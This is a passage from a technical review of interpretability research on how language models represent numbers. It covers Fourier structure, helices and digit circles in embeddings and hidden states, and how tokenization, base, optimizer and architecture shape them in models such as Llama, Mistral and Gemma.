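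On the unaltered text, kappa was 96.1% for remainders after division by 2, 85.4% for 10, and only 63.5% for 5. The probe got the last digit right for about 87% of numbers and the remainder after division by 5 for about 71%. This gap is odd because the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, so the representations contained the information needed for a higher score.

A linear probe could not combine the digits as needed. To detect a remainder of 3 after division by 5, it must give high scores to numbers ending in 3 or 8. These lie at opposite points on the T = 10 circle, where any direction that raises one score lowers the other. The probe therefore needs separate waves of period 5, which were presumably weaker in this model. A low kappa can mean that a remainder is hard for a linear probe to read, even when the embeddings determine it.

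The other divisors followed the pattern seen in small pretrained models, with a kappa of 34.9% for 4 and roughly chance-level results for 3, 7 and 9. During training, the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 rose smoothly along with the probes' accuracy. By contrast, small networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorize their examples for a long time before they suddenly generalize, a pattern called grokking. A model trained on new text at every step has much less opportunity to memorize.

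### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

Fu and colleagues next returned to the unaltered text and trained a 12-layer LSTM and two models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, that use a running summary in place of attention, as the original Mamba does. They also compared two optimizers, the procedures that use training errors to update a network's weights. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Muon, which is newer, updates a whole weight matrix at once and evens out the size of the change across the matrix's directions.

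The comparison also includes two older ways of making word vectors from the same text. PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) starts from a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs near each other than chance would predict. Word2vec trains a very small network to predict a word's neighbours.

| System | Kappa at T = 10 with Muon | Kappa at T = 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
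| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM, 12 layers | No result | Near chance |

Word2vec scored 29.3% and PPMI 27.1%. All of these systems have clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

Readable remainders evidently do not require attention, which agrees with the results for pretrained Mamba models. With AdamW, Mamba-2 beats the transformer. The ranking of the three successful architectures thus depends on the optimizer, so it is weak evidence that any one of them is better.

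Muon's effect on the transformer, 13 points, is as large as that of cutting its context from 1,024 tokens to 64. The effect is indirect, because Fu and colleagues used Muon only for the weight matrices inside the network and trained the embeddings with AdamW, at the same learning rate as in the other runs. The number embeddings must therefore have differed because the layers above them learned differently. Published models seldom differ in optimizer alone, so the optimizer could account for some of the unexplained differences between them.

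The LSTM's failure is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the architecture rather than a lack of capacity, because a 4-layer LSTM did no better or worse than the 12-layer one. This rules out excessive depth as the only cause, but it doesn't show that a larger LSTM would also fail. The 12-layer LSTM already had only about half as many parameters outside the embedding table as the other three models, and it lacked the normalization layers that keep the size of their signals stable.

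Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 also process text recurrently, so recurrence itself cannot be the obstacle. The LSTM did worse even than word2vec, which learns only from which words occur near each other. A network that learned how common each number is but made little use of context would be expected to produce this result. The problem may be specific to this LSTM. If it predicted text much worse than the transformer did, the failure would be due to its training and would reveal little about LSTMs in general.

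### Readable remainders and learning to add

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a model with readable remainders learns arithmetic faster. They fine-tuned the transformer trained on ordinary text and the one trained on randomly resampled numbers to add numbers of up to six and up to nine digits, and tracked their results on 5,000 sums. The model trained on ordinary text learned much faster in both cases.

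This is weak evidence that readable remainders help. Both models had Fourier spikes, so the spikes alone do not give a model the same head start. But a model trained only on random numbers could not have learned that 48 is close to 47, or that numbers have an order at all. The comparison removes everything the text teaches about numbers except their frequency, and the readable remainders are only one part of what it removes. The earlier finding that pretrained embeddings help GPT-2-small learn addition has the same limitation. A better test would compare two models that represent size equally well and differ only in how readable the remainders are.

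### Circles from word co-occurrence

These experiments show that a number's surroundings matter, but they do not explain why learning from them should produce circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation for similar patterns in months, years and places. They start from word2vec and related methods, whose vectors can be calculated from a table of co-occurrences. The entry for words i and j is

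M(i, j) = 2 · (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P(i) is the overall frequency of word i. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict, and it is close to the logarithm of the ratio P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)). Word2vec in effect finds the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors, and uses them as the coordinates of the word vectors.

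Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that March and May have the same entry as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the table is then the row above it moved along by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Moving a wave along by one place only changes its phase, and for this reason the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Each frequency contributes a pair of coordinates,

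√λ · cos(kx) and √λ · sin(kx),

where x is the month's position in the year, k is the frequency, and λ is the strength of that frequency in the co-occurrence pattern. The two coordinates together make a circle.

The size of each circle depends on how co-occurrence changes with distance. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance for both months and years, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. For months, this wave completes one cycle a year, so the first two principal components show the twelve months in a ring. Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B.

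The circle does not depend on the months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence entry between two months to the value expected by chance, word vectors with 1,000 coordinates still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski", are also seasonal, and how often they occur with each month supplies the missing information. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

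The same effect is weaker for numbers. With one number token per segment, Fu and colleagues' transformer never related two numbers to each other, but the last digit was still partly readable from what the model had learned from the surrounding words. Kappa fell by nearly half, a much larger drop than for months.

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another sequence their theory should cover, but they did not test any. The exponential version of the theory would explain the slow waves in number embeddings, and therefore the part of the embeddings that tracks size. It would not explain the period-10 circle, because the strength of the waves falls steadily with frequency and has no peak at period 10.

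Their general result allows any co-occurrence pattern, though, and a very small change can create the peak. For example, if the numbers from 0 to 999 are on a ring and the table entry for two numbers a distance d apart is exp(−d/20), the slowest wave has a strength λ of 39, while the wave of period 10 has a strength of 0.26, almost the same as its neighbours. If numbers with the same last digit then occur together about 5% more often than their distance predicts, their entries rise by 0.05. Each number shares its last digit with a hundred numbers on the ring, counting itself, so the strength at period 10 rises by 100 × 0.05 = 5, to 5.26. The harmonics at periods 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2 also rise by 5, while the neighbouring frequencies do not change. The vectors would therefore have a slow component for size and circles for the last digit, much like a helix.

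The assumption that all last digits behave alike is doubtful. For calendar years, Karkada and colleagues found that the two world wars distort the curve, because Wikipedia has so much text about those years. Round numbers could distort the pattern for numbers far more. If 40 and 50 occur together unusually often because people use them as estimates, but 43 and 53 do not, the co-occurrence table gains a single pattern that separates multiples of 10 from all other numbers. That pattern has the same spectral peaks as the symmetric one, but it shows only whether a number ends in 0, so a probe could not use it to tell a final 3 from a final 7. Co-occurrence can therefore produce these peaks with or without readable remainders, depending on whether the extra co-occurrence applies to every last digit.

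PPMI and word2vec learn only from co-occurrence between pairs of words, so their scores roughly indicate how much such co-occurrence can explain. Both reach a kappa of just under 30% for the last digit, about a third of the transformer's score on the same text. The transformer scored 40.3% even when it could learn only from adjacent tokens, so part of its advantage comes from how it learns and not from having more context. A theory of pairwise co-occurrence could therefore explain some of the readable structure in number embeddings, but on present evidence it leaves out most of what a transformer learns.

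## Training experiments on tokenization

All the models in those experiments used the same tokenizer, so the experiments could not show whether the way a number is split into tokens affects how a model represents it. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters only on addition. Each example was a sum such as 347 + 231 = 578, and only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the training error. They trained each model on 3 billion tokens and did two runs with each optimizer, AdamW and Muon.

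Some models added numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into three-digit chunks. With both optimizers, these models learned to add almost perfectly. The Fourier spectra of their number embeddings had sharp spikes, and linear probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost without error. The other models added only numbers with a sum of 999 or less, so each addend and answer was a single token. Their spectra differed from run to run, and probe accuracy was near chance for every divisor.

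Circular probes, which fit the ten last digits in order around a circle, gave a similar result. They identified the last digit of unseen numbers correctly 84% of the time in a model trained on the longer sums and 11% of the time in one trained on the shorter sums. The 84% accuracy shows that the last digits form tight groups, but it doesn't prove that they lie on a circle, because a probe can project ten well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space into a ring in any order.

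### A carry, worked through

Fu and colleagues trace the difference to what happens when a chunk overflows. Take 347,862 + 231,475 = 579,337. In three-digit chunks, the addends are 347|862 and 231|475, and the answer is 579|337. Each chunk of the answer follows the rule

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching chunks of the addends and γᵢ is the carry from the chunk to the right, either 0 or 1. The right-hand chunks add up to 862 + 475 = 1337, so the model must output 337 and carry 1. The left-hand chunks then give 347 + 231 + 1 = 579.

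The model therefore has to give the same output for a total of 1337 as for a total of 337. These totals are 1000 apart on a number line but coincide on a circle of period 10, where 862 is at 72° and 475 is at 180°. The two angles add up to 252°, the position of every number ending in 7. A circle of period 7 does not work because 7 does not divide 1000, so the result is off by one step whenever a chunk overflows. On that circle, 862 is one step from the start and 475 is six steps, so their total is back at the start, but 337 is one step past it.

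These models use the same embedding table for input and output, so training them to predict the right output chunk also shapes the number embeddings. Fu and colleagues conclude that overflow pushes the embeddings towards periods that divide 1000, including 2, 5 and 10.

The argument explains why a number line fails, but it does not single out the periods 2, 5 and 10. Any wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 1000 steps handles overflow correctly, including one with 137 cycles and a period of about 7.3. There are 500 such frequencies, and they make up the whole spectrum of a thousand embeddings apart from the constant term. Something else must favour the short decimal periods, perhaps that they break the task into small pieces. When 862 and 475 are added to give 337 after overflow, the last digit, 7, depends only on the last digits 2 and 5. There are just 100 pairs of last digits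 to learn, compared with a million pairs of chunks.

The direction of splitting could matter too. The rule assumes that chunks line up from the right, but Llama 3's tokenizer splits from the left, so 2164 + 32571 = 34735 becomes 216|4 + 325|71 = 347|35. To output 35, the model needs the last digit of 216. If the training numbers were split this way, the task would directly reward number representations from which the last digit can be read.

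### Sums that fit in one token

A model can add with a plain number line when the answer is always a single token, because there is no overflow to handle. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) showed how this works in a very small network that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, which outputs the answer.

Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. It will also get 5 + 9 right, without having seen it, if the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8. Evenly spaced points along a line meet this condition for every pair of sums with the same answer. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that a training set with about 40% of the possible sums is usually enough to leave the line as the only arrangement that fits, and the results from their trained networks matched this calculation.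 When they switched to modular addition, where answers wrap around, the embeddings formed a circle.

The single-token runs by Fu and colleagues show that this task does little to constrain a larger model. With Muon, the embeddings developed Fourier peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, since any period works without overflow. With AdamW, one run suddenly started solving unseen sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never even memorized all its training sums. The successful AdamW run is the most informative because it learned to add while its accuracy on remainders stayed near chance.

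The two tasks also differ in how much there is to memorize. Only about 500,000 sums fit in single tokens, so each model saw every training sum roughly a thousand times, whereas sums of nine-digit numbers rarely repeat. Fu and colleagues therefore trained two more models on the same six-digit sums, one with three-digit chunks and the other with a single token for most of the numbers. Again, only the model with chunks developed the spikes and the readable remainders.

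This comparison removes one difference but adds another, because a model with a token for most numbers below a million must learn hundreds of times as many embeddings, each of which appears in far fewer sums. A cleaner test would keep the thousand single-token numbers and ask for the sum modulo 1000, so that only the handling of overflow changed. Zhong and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained networks to add modulo 59 with one embedding per number, and the embeddings usually formed circles. This supports the view that circles come from answers that wrap around, which multi-token addition also requires.

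### Addition in bases 10, 15 and 16

If the number system determines the periods, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Remainders a linear probe can read | Fourier peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 | At the matching periods |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 | At the matching periods |
| 16 | None | At arbitrary frequencies |

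The base-15 result is the most useful because it shows that transformers are not inherently biased toward periods 2 and 10. Remainders after division by 3 can't be read from many small pretrained models, but they can be read perfectly when the base is a multiple of 3.

Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If two numbers have no common factor other than 1, the remainders after division by each of them together determine the remainder after division by their product. In base 10, a model can therefore find the last digit of a sum by working out its remainders for 2 and 5 separately. For 7 + 5, both digits leave 1 when divided by 2, and these remainders add to 2, which leaves 0. When divided by 5, the digits leave 2 and 0, which add to 2. The only digit with remainders 0 and 2 is 2, the last digit of 12. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16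 is a power of 2, so it can't be split into smaller factors that have no common factor.

The theorem fits the three results but doesn't fully explain them. In base 16, the parity of a sum still depends only on the parity of its addends, so parity is as easy to learn as in base 10. When the model has to output a three-digit chunk, the theorem would split 1000 into 8 and 125, which gives no special role to 2 and 5.

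Circles can also form without a split of this kind, since Zhong and colleagues found them with a modulus of 59, which is prime. The base-16 model's arbitrary Fourier peaks leave open the possibility that it has circles with periods the remainder probes cannot detect. A model that had failed to learn base-16 addition would produce the same null result, and in that case the result would not be evidence about the representation the task needs.

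### Separating input tokens from output tokens

A tokenizer determines what a model reads and what it must produce in one step. With whole-number tokens, a model must work out all of 578 before it outputs anything, whereas a model with single-digit tokens produces the 5, 7 and 8 in three steps. Baeumel and colleagues separated the effects of input and output tokenization by training four kinds of model, one for each combination of single-digit or whole-number tokens in the addends and the answer.

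Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 models with different random seeds, learning rates and amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and had to add numbers with a sum of at most 999. All four kinds of model shared one vocabulary, which had a token for every integer from 0 to 999. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints of each kind on 500 unseen sums.

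| Addends | Answer | Whole answer correct | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

In the table, models do badly only when both the addends and the answer are whole numbers. Numbers are never split into digits in that condition, so a model can learn that 347 ends in 7 only from the sums. Changing the answer to digits raises accuracy by 13.3 points when the addends are whole numbers and by 1.1 points when they are digits. Changing the addends to digits has almost the same effect, raising accuracy by 13.6 points when the answer is a whole number and by 1.4 points when it is in digits. These results do not support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that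 the output format drives the differences in performance and the input format hardly matters.

The training curves fit the paper's conclusion better, because models with the same output format learned at similar rates. But the curves come from a single setting with a learning rate of 0.0001, and the best checkpoints of both mixed designs came from a rate ten times higher.

The models that read and wrote only whole numbers make the errors a number line would produce. They get the hundreds digit right far more often than the units digit, as expected if they represent the answer's approximate size but not its remainders. Circular probes also failed to find the answer's digits in these models, and Baeumel and colleagues infer that the models do not encode the digits in circular form. In the models that read digits and wrote whole numbers, circular probes recovered all three digits, so whole-number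 output does not prevent a circular code when the input shows the digits.

### What a model knows before it answers

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes at the equals sign to read each digit of the coming answer. For these experiments they wrote every number backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Because carries pass from the units to the tens and then to the hundreds, a model that writes the units first can work out each digit without considering later ones. Any later digits that a probe finds are therefore not yet needed for the model's output.

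The models that answered in digits had computed only the first digit. At the last layer, the linear probes identified the second digit with 11% or 12% accuracy, depending on the input format, and the third with 10% or 18% accuracy, where chance is 10%. In the models that answered with a whole number, all three digits became readable by the last layer, though a linear probe had difficulty reading the units digit when the addends were also whole numbers.

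Normal digit order requires some looking ahead. The answer to 347 + 231 starts with 5, but the answer to 347 + 261 starts with 6, because the tens add up to 10. Probes on models trained this way found more of the later digits:

| Addends | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
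| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Both kinds of model in this table write their answers in digits, so the large gap between the rows in normal order must come from the input format. The model needs to determine only whether there is a carry. With random digits, the carry alone would let a probe guess the next digit correctly about 19% of the time. The models with whole-number addends evidently go well beyond this and compute much of the answer in advance, although training never rewards them for preparing later digits early.

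These results affect where to look for a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix for a sum at the last token of the prompt, in models that output the sum as one token. A model that outputs the sum digit by digit may never represent the complete sum at that position, and how much of it the model represents there can depend on the order of the digits and the format of the addends.

Larger models also learn arithmetic from scratch more easily with short tokens. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on addition and multiplication with tokens of one, two or three digits. Models using one-digit tokens consistently needed the least training data. The differences were much smaller when they fine-tuned Pythia models pretrained on text.

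Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of single-digit tokens to frequency, because each of ten digit tokens appears far more often than each of a thousand number tokens. That is plausible for their training sets, which had at most 524,288 examples. It poorly explains the results of Baeumel and colleagues, whose models saw each number token about 150,000 times on average and still struggled when whole numbers were on both sides. Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured only performance, so it is unknown whether their models differed in how they represented numbers.

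### Digits in models that multiply

Even the ten single-digit tokens can have periodic structure. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, again with the units first. The one trained only on problems and answers got fewer than 1% completely right. The other started with written intermediate steps, which Bai and colleagues gradually removed until it had to answer directly, and it got 100% right.

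In the successful model, PCA of the final hidden states showed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The first direction separates odd digits from even ones, and the next two form a circle of period 5, so the even digits make one pentagon and the odd digits make a parallel one. The digits 2 and 7 sit at matching corners of the two pentagons because both leave 2 when divided by 5. The prism identifies a digit by its remainders after division by 2 and 5, the same split that Fu and colleagues use for base 10. It is better evidence of repetition than a ring of ten digits in order, because the digits go round the period-5 circle twice.

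Bai and colleagues fitted each set of ten values, one per digit, with a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. The median R² was 0.99 for the final hidden states, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP, and 0.84 for the embeddings. The first two figures are strong evidence of periodic structure, but the figure for the embeddings is not, because ten digits evenly spaced along a straight line would also score 0.84. Bai and colleagues got perfect fits by adding the remaining waves, but a full set of waves can fit any ten values perfectly.

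The unsuccessful model had no obvious pattern in the corresponding hidden states, but this doesn't show that multiplication requires a prism. Bai and colleagues compared the models at the third digit of the answer, which the unsuccessful model also eventually learned to predict. It failed mainly on the middle digits, which depend on many pairs of digits in the two factors. An extra training signal for the running total raised accuracy to 99%, but Bai and colleagues did not report whether the model trained this way also formed a prism.

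Small changes to the format can matter as much as the choice of tokens. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on the same kind of multiplication, but in normal digit order. Three models trained with a space token between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right, while a model trained without the spaces got 1%. The gap is far larger than the variation between the three runs with spaces, though they trained only one model without them.

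They suggest this is because the hidden state at a digit normally has to represent that digit and predict the next one, whereas the state at a space only has to predict. The spaces also give the model more positions for computation, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

After training, the digit embeddings formed a circle in order of value. The hidden states at the spaces formed a second circle, ordered by the carry into the next digit, which can be as large as 30 in multiplication. Satariyan and colleagues tested this second circle by activation patching. They paired problems in which the digit products for one column had the same or nearly the same sum, but the carry into that column was 5 in one problem and 10 in the other. Copying the state at the space from one problem to the other changed the answer digit to the one implied by the new carry in up to 84% of cases. The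 model therefore uses something in that state, although it could be the column total with the carry already added rather than the carry itself.

This ring is not necessarily periodic in the way a helix is. Carries range from 0 to 30 without wrapping around, and a curved path through ordered values can look like a nearly closed ring.

### Why pretrained models have circles anyway

GPT-J and Llama 3 have helices for single-token numbers, unlike the models in the single-token experiments, because they were trained on text. Ordinary text, like overflow, can give models periodic embeddings, so pretrained models already have the circles when they start to add. A model trained only on single-token sums has neither text nor overflow to produce them.

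Results from models of very different sizes fit this account. Baeumel and colleagues' single-token models had 3.4 million parameters, and Fu and colleagues' had about 300 million. When Zhou, Fu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL architecture on single-token sums without text, the model had no Fourier spikes either.

The text route does not require regular chunks. GPT-2's tokenizer splits longer numbers irregularly, so the modulo-1000 rule does not apply to them consistently, but linear probes still recover the last digit from GPT-2's embeddings almost perfectly. Llama 3 has regular chunks, and its training text presumably included many sums and tables with long numbers, so both routes are possible. No experiment has measured how much each route contributes.

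Neither route guarantees regular embeddings in a large model, as OLMo 2 32B shows. The toy experiments identify training conditions that can produce periodic structure, but they cannot show how strongly those conditions affect embeddings when sums are only a small part of the training data.

The experiment with separate input and output tokens is especially hard to repeat at scale because production models use one tokenizer for both. Baeumel and colleagues also point out that later training stages change the task. A model that learns to write out intermediate steps no longer has to work out the whole answer at once. The multiplication model of Satariyan and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with written steps.

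Differences in tokenization can also distort comparisons between published models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning and found that only 11 described how the models split numbers into tokens. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference. The same problem affects comparisons of helices, such as the one between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B.

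## Pretrained models that read numbers one digit at a time

Gemma, Qwen and Mistral have no token for 47, so the embedding tests that worked for Llama are of little use for them. In those tests, Fu and colleagues trained a probe on some numbers ending in 7 and tested it on others. A single-digit model has only one embedding per last digit, so holding out 7 leaves no other number ending in 7 to train on.

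A Fourier transform over ten digits doesn't help much either. It can reveal a repeating T = 5 circle, as in the pentagonal prism that Bai and colleagues found, but not the helix's two longer periods. The hidden states are therefore the place to look for a helix in these models.

### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) studies the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from the mistakes models make when adding numbers. The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

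Wrong carries could explain some of this, but comparing two numbers involves no carrying. Llama chose the larger of two numbers correctly 94% of the time when only the units digit differed, 97% when only the tens digit differed, and 92% when only the hundreds digit differed. If it were comparing noisy positions on a number line, it should have done much worse when only the units digit differed.

Levy and Geva then gave both models the numbers from 1 to 2000 and took the hidden state at each number's last token. They trained a circular probe for each digit, with digit d at angle 36° × d, so the three probes for 347 should give 108°, 144° and 252°. They trained on 1,800 numbers, tested on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if the probes got every digit right. They also wrote the numbers in other bases, including base 2000, where a single circular probe has to give the whole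 value.

| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 2000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The averages leave out the earliest layers, where the models have not yet combined the tokens of longer numbers.

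Base 2000 is a severe test because its positions are only 0.18° apart, compared with 36° in base 10. A probe accurate to within one degree would be perfect in base 10 but nearly useless in base 2000. The failure shows that no single circle stores the value exactly, but a helix doesn't need one that does, because it combines several circles for precision. Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe, which combines many waves, read almost every number exactly from Llama 3 1B's embeddings.

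Bases 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison, since their digits are spaced about as widely as decimal ones. The probes fail on both, which is good evidence that the hidden states are organized by decimal digit. Base 5 works fairly well because 5 divides 10, so a number's last digits in base 5 depend only on its last decimal digits. 2 also divides 10, but numbers near 2000 have eleven binary digits, and the probes must get them all right.

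It is less clear that the digits lie on circles, since circular probes also work on well-separated clusters. Mistral's perfect score could simply reflect that models retain information about recent tokens, as they do in ordinary text, since the units digit is the current token and the other digits are the tokens just before it. Strings of the letters A to J would be a useful control.

The evidence for Llama is stronger because Llama reads 347 as one token. Probes trained on numerals also recovered up to 68.6% of the numbers from zero to fifty when Levy and Geva wrote them as words, such as "twenty-two".

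To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changed the number's hidden state at layer 3. They reversed both coordinates on one digit's circle, which moves the digit to the opposite point, five steps away. Reversing the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half its answers were within roughly one step of that digit from the intended number. A comparable change along a linear direction gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

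The effect is real but modest, and it required enlarging the reversed coordinates by a factor of 19. The near misses might come from other circles for the same digit. Moving a digit by five changes its parity, but the intervention did not deliberately change any separate T = 2 component, which would track parity. If the units digit of 375 moves to 0 while that component still indicates an odd number, 369 or 371 would be a compromise, since both are odd and close to 370.

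Levy and Geva did not intervene on Mistral, so their experiment gives no causal evidence for a single-digit model.

### How digit circles differ from a helix

The units-digit circle is the same thing as the helix's T = 10 circle, but the tens-digit circle is not the T = 100 circle. The numbers 47 and 52 show the difference:

| Circle | 47 | 52 | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit | 252° | 72° | 180° |
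| Helix, T = 10 | 252° | 72° | 180° |
| Tens digit | 144° | 180° | 36° |
| Helix, T = 100 | 169.2° | 187.2° | 18° |

The tens-digit circle has ten positions, so all the numbers from 40 to 49 sit at 144°, and 50 sits 36° further on. On the T = 100 circle, consecutive numbers, including 49 and 50, are 3.6° apart.

Levy and Geva's probes cannot distinguish a helix from a separate circle for each digit. If you rotate the helix's T = 100 circle back by 16.2°, every number lies closer to the position of its own tens digit than to any other, so a perfect helix would give the tens-digit probe a perfect score. A Fourier spectrum would hardly help, because 97% of the power in a tens-digit circle is at period 100. The probe's errors would be more informative, because on a T = 100 circle a slightly noisy probe would misread the tens digit mainly in numbers next to a change of tens digit, such as 49 and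 50.

A model that adds with digit circles needs a separate way to handle carries, whereas the Clock algorithm on a helix does not. For example, 47 and 25 are at 169.2° and 90° on the T = 100 circle, which add up to 259.2°, the position of 72. On the tens-digit circle, 4 and 2 are at 144° and 72°, which add up to 216°, the position of 6. The correct tens digit is 7, because adding the ones digits, 7 and 5, produces a carry.

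### Separate neurons for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. In 347 + 231, for example, a units neuron would respond to the 7 and the 1 and ignore the other digits. They scored every MLP neuron by how well its activation separated problems with different digits in a given place, and grouped the high scorers into units, tens and hundreds circuits. These circuits include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B.

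They then copied one circuit's activations from one sum into another. For example, copying the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the second answer to 573. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the intended one.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
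| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the selection threshold that worked best for each circuit. All three models have tokens for whole three-digit numbers, so the tokenizer alone doesn't explain the separation by digit. This separation doesn't rule out a helix, because neurons that follow waves of period 2, 5 or 10 also depend only on the numbers' last digits and would count as units neurons here.

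A further experiment on Llama 3 8B with carries is harder to reconcile with a pure helix. Baeumel and colleagues took the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and copied it into 347 + 231 = 578. Across many such problems, answers like 572, which change only the units digit, gained much more than answers like 582, which also raise the tens digit by one. A helix predicts that the two kinds of answer would gain about equally over random digits. In this example, the last-digit circles would indicate 2 while the rest still indicated 578, which favors 582 because it is the nearest number ending in 2. With other digits, the nearest number is the one that keeps the tens digit. The result suggests that Llama represents the tens digit as a digit and determines carries somewhere else.

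The same paper's results for Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes single digits, are quite different. At the last token before the answer, the hundreds circuit takes up 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer from layer 28 to the end. The tens circuit is large only from layer 28 to 31, and there is no units circuit. Copying the hundreds circuit changes the first digit almost every time, but this is weak evidence because it replaces most of the neurons.

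At that point Gemma has to write only the hundreds digit, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it briefly processes the tens to detect a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann had reported similar behaviour in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025). While Gemma and Mistral produced the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes read that digit well, the next one less well, and the last one correctly less than 24% of the time at every layer. The small digit-output models that Baeumel and colleagues trained on reversed numbers likewise computed only the digit they were about to write.

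In such models, these findings largely rule out a helix for the whole sum at the end of the prompt. A state that contains almost no information about the sum's last digit cannot contain circles of period 2, 5 and 10 for that sum. The addends could still have helices at their own positions.

### A ring of answer digits, or an arc

A model may represent the first digit of its answer on a separate circle. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums and applied PCA to its hidden states at the equals sign. At layer 15, the states showed no clear grouping by the answer's hundreds digit. At layer 25, near the end of the model, they formed clusters arranged in a circle. In the last few layers, circular probes identified the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time.

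An ordinary classifier did about as well as the circular probe, so the accuracy is evidence for clusters but not for a circle. The PCA plot cannot show whether the digits close into a ring, because it is missing 0 and 1. Both addends were at least 100 and the sums were below 1000, so the hundreds digit of the sum was always between 2 and 9. The plot's layout could also come from the output vectors of the digit tokens, since the hidden state must match one of them for the model to write that digit.

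Results from other models that read one digit at a time suggest that they represent digits along an open arc. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined the final hidden state before the model produced a digit in the middle of the answer. The states formed ten clusters in order from 0 to 9, with paths between neighbouring digits but none between 9 and 0. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed broadly similar layouts.

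The plots come from UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but can distort the overall shape. However, Wen and colleagues also saw signs of the gap when they measured distances in Qwen3-4B's original hidden-state space. On a true T = 10 circle, 9 would be as close to 0 as 4 is to 5.

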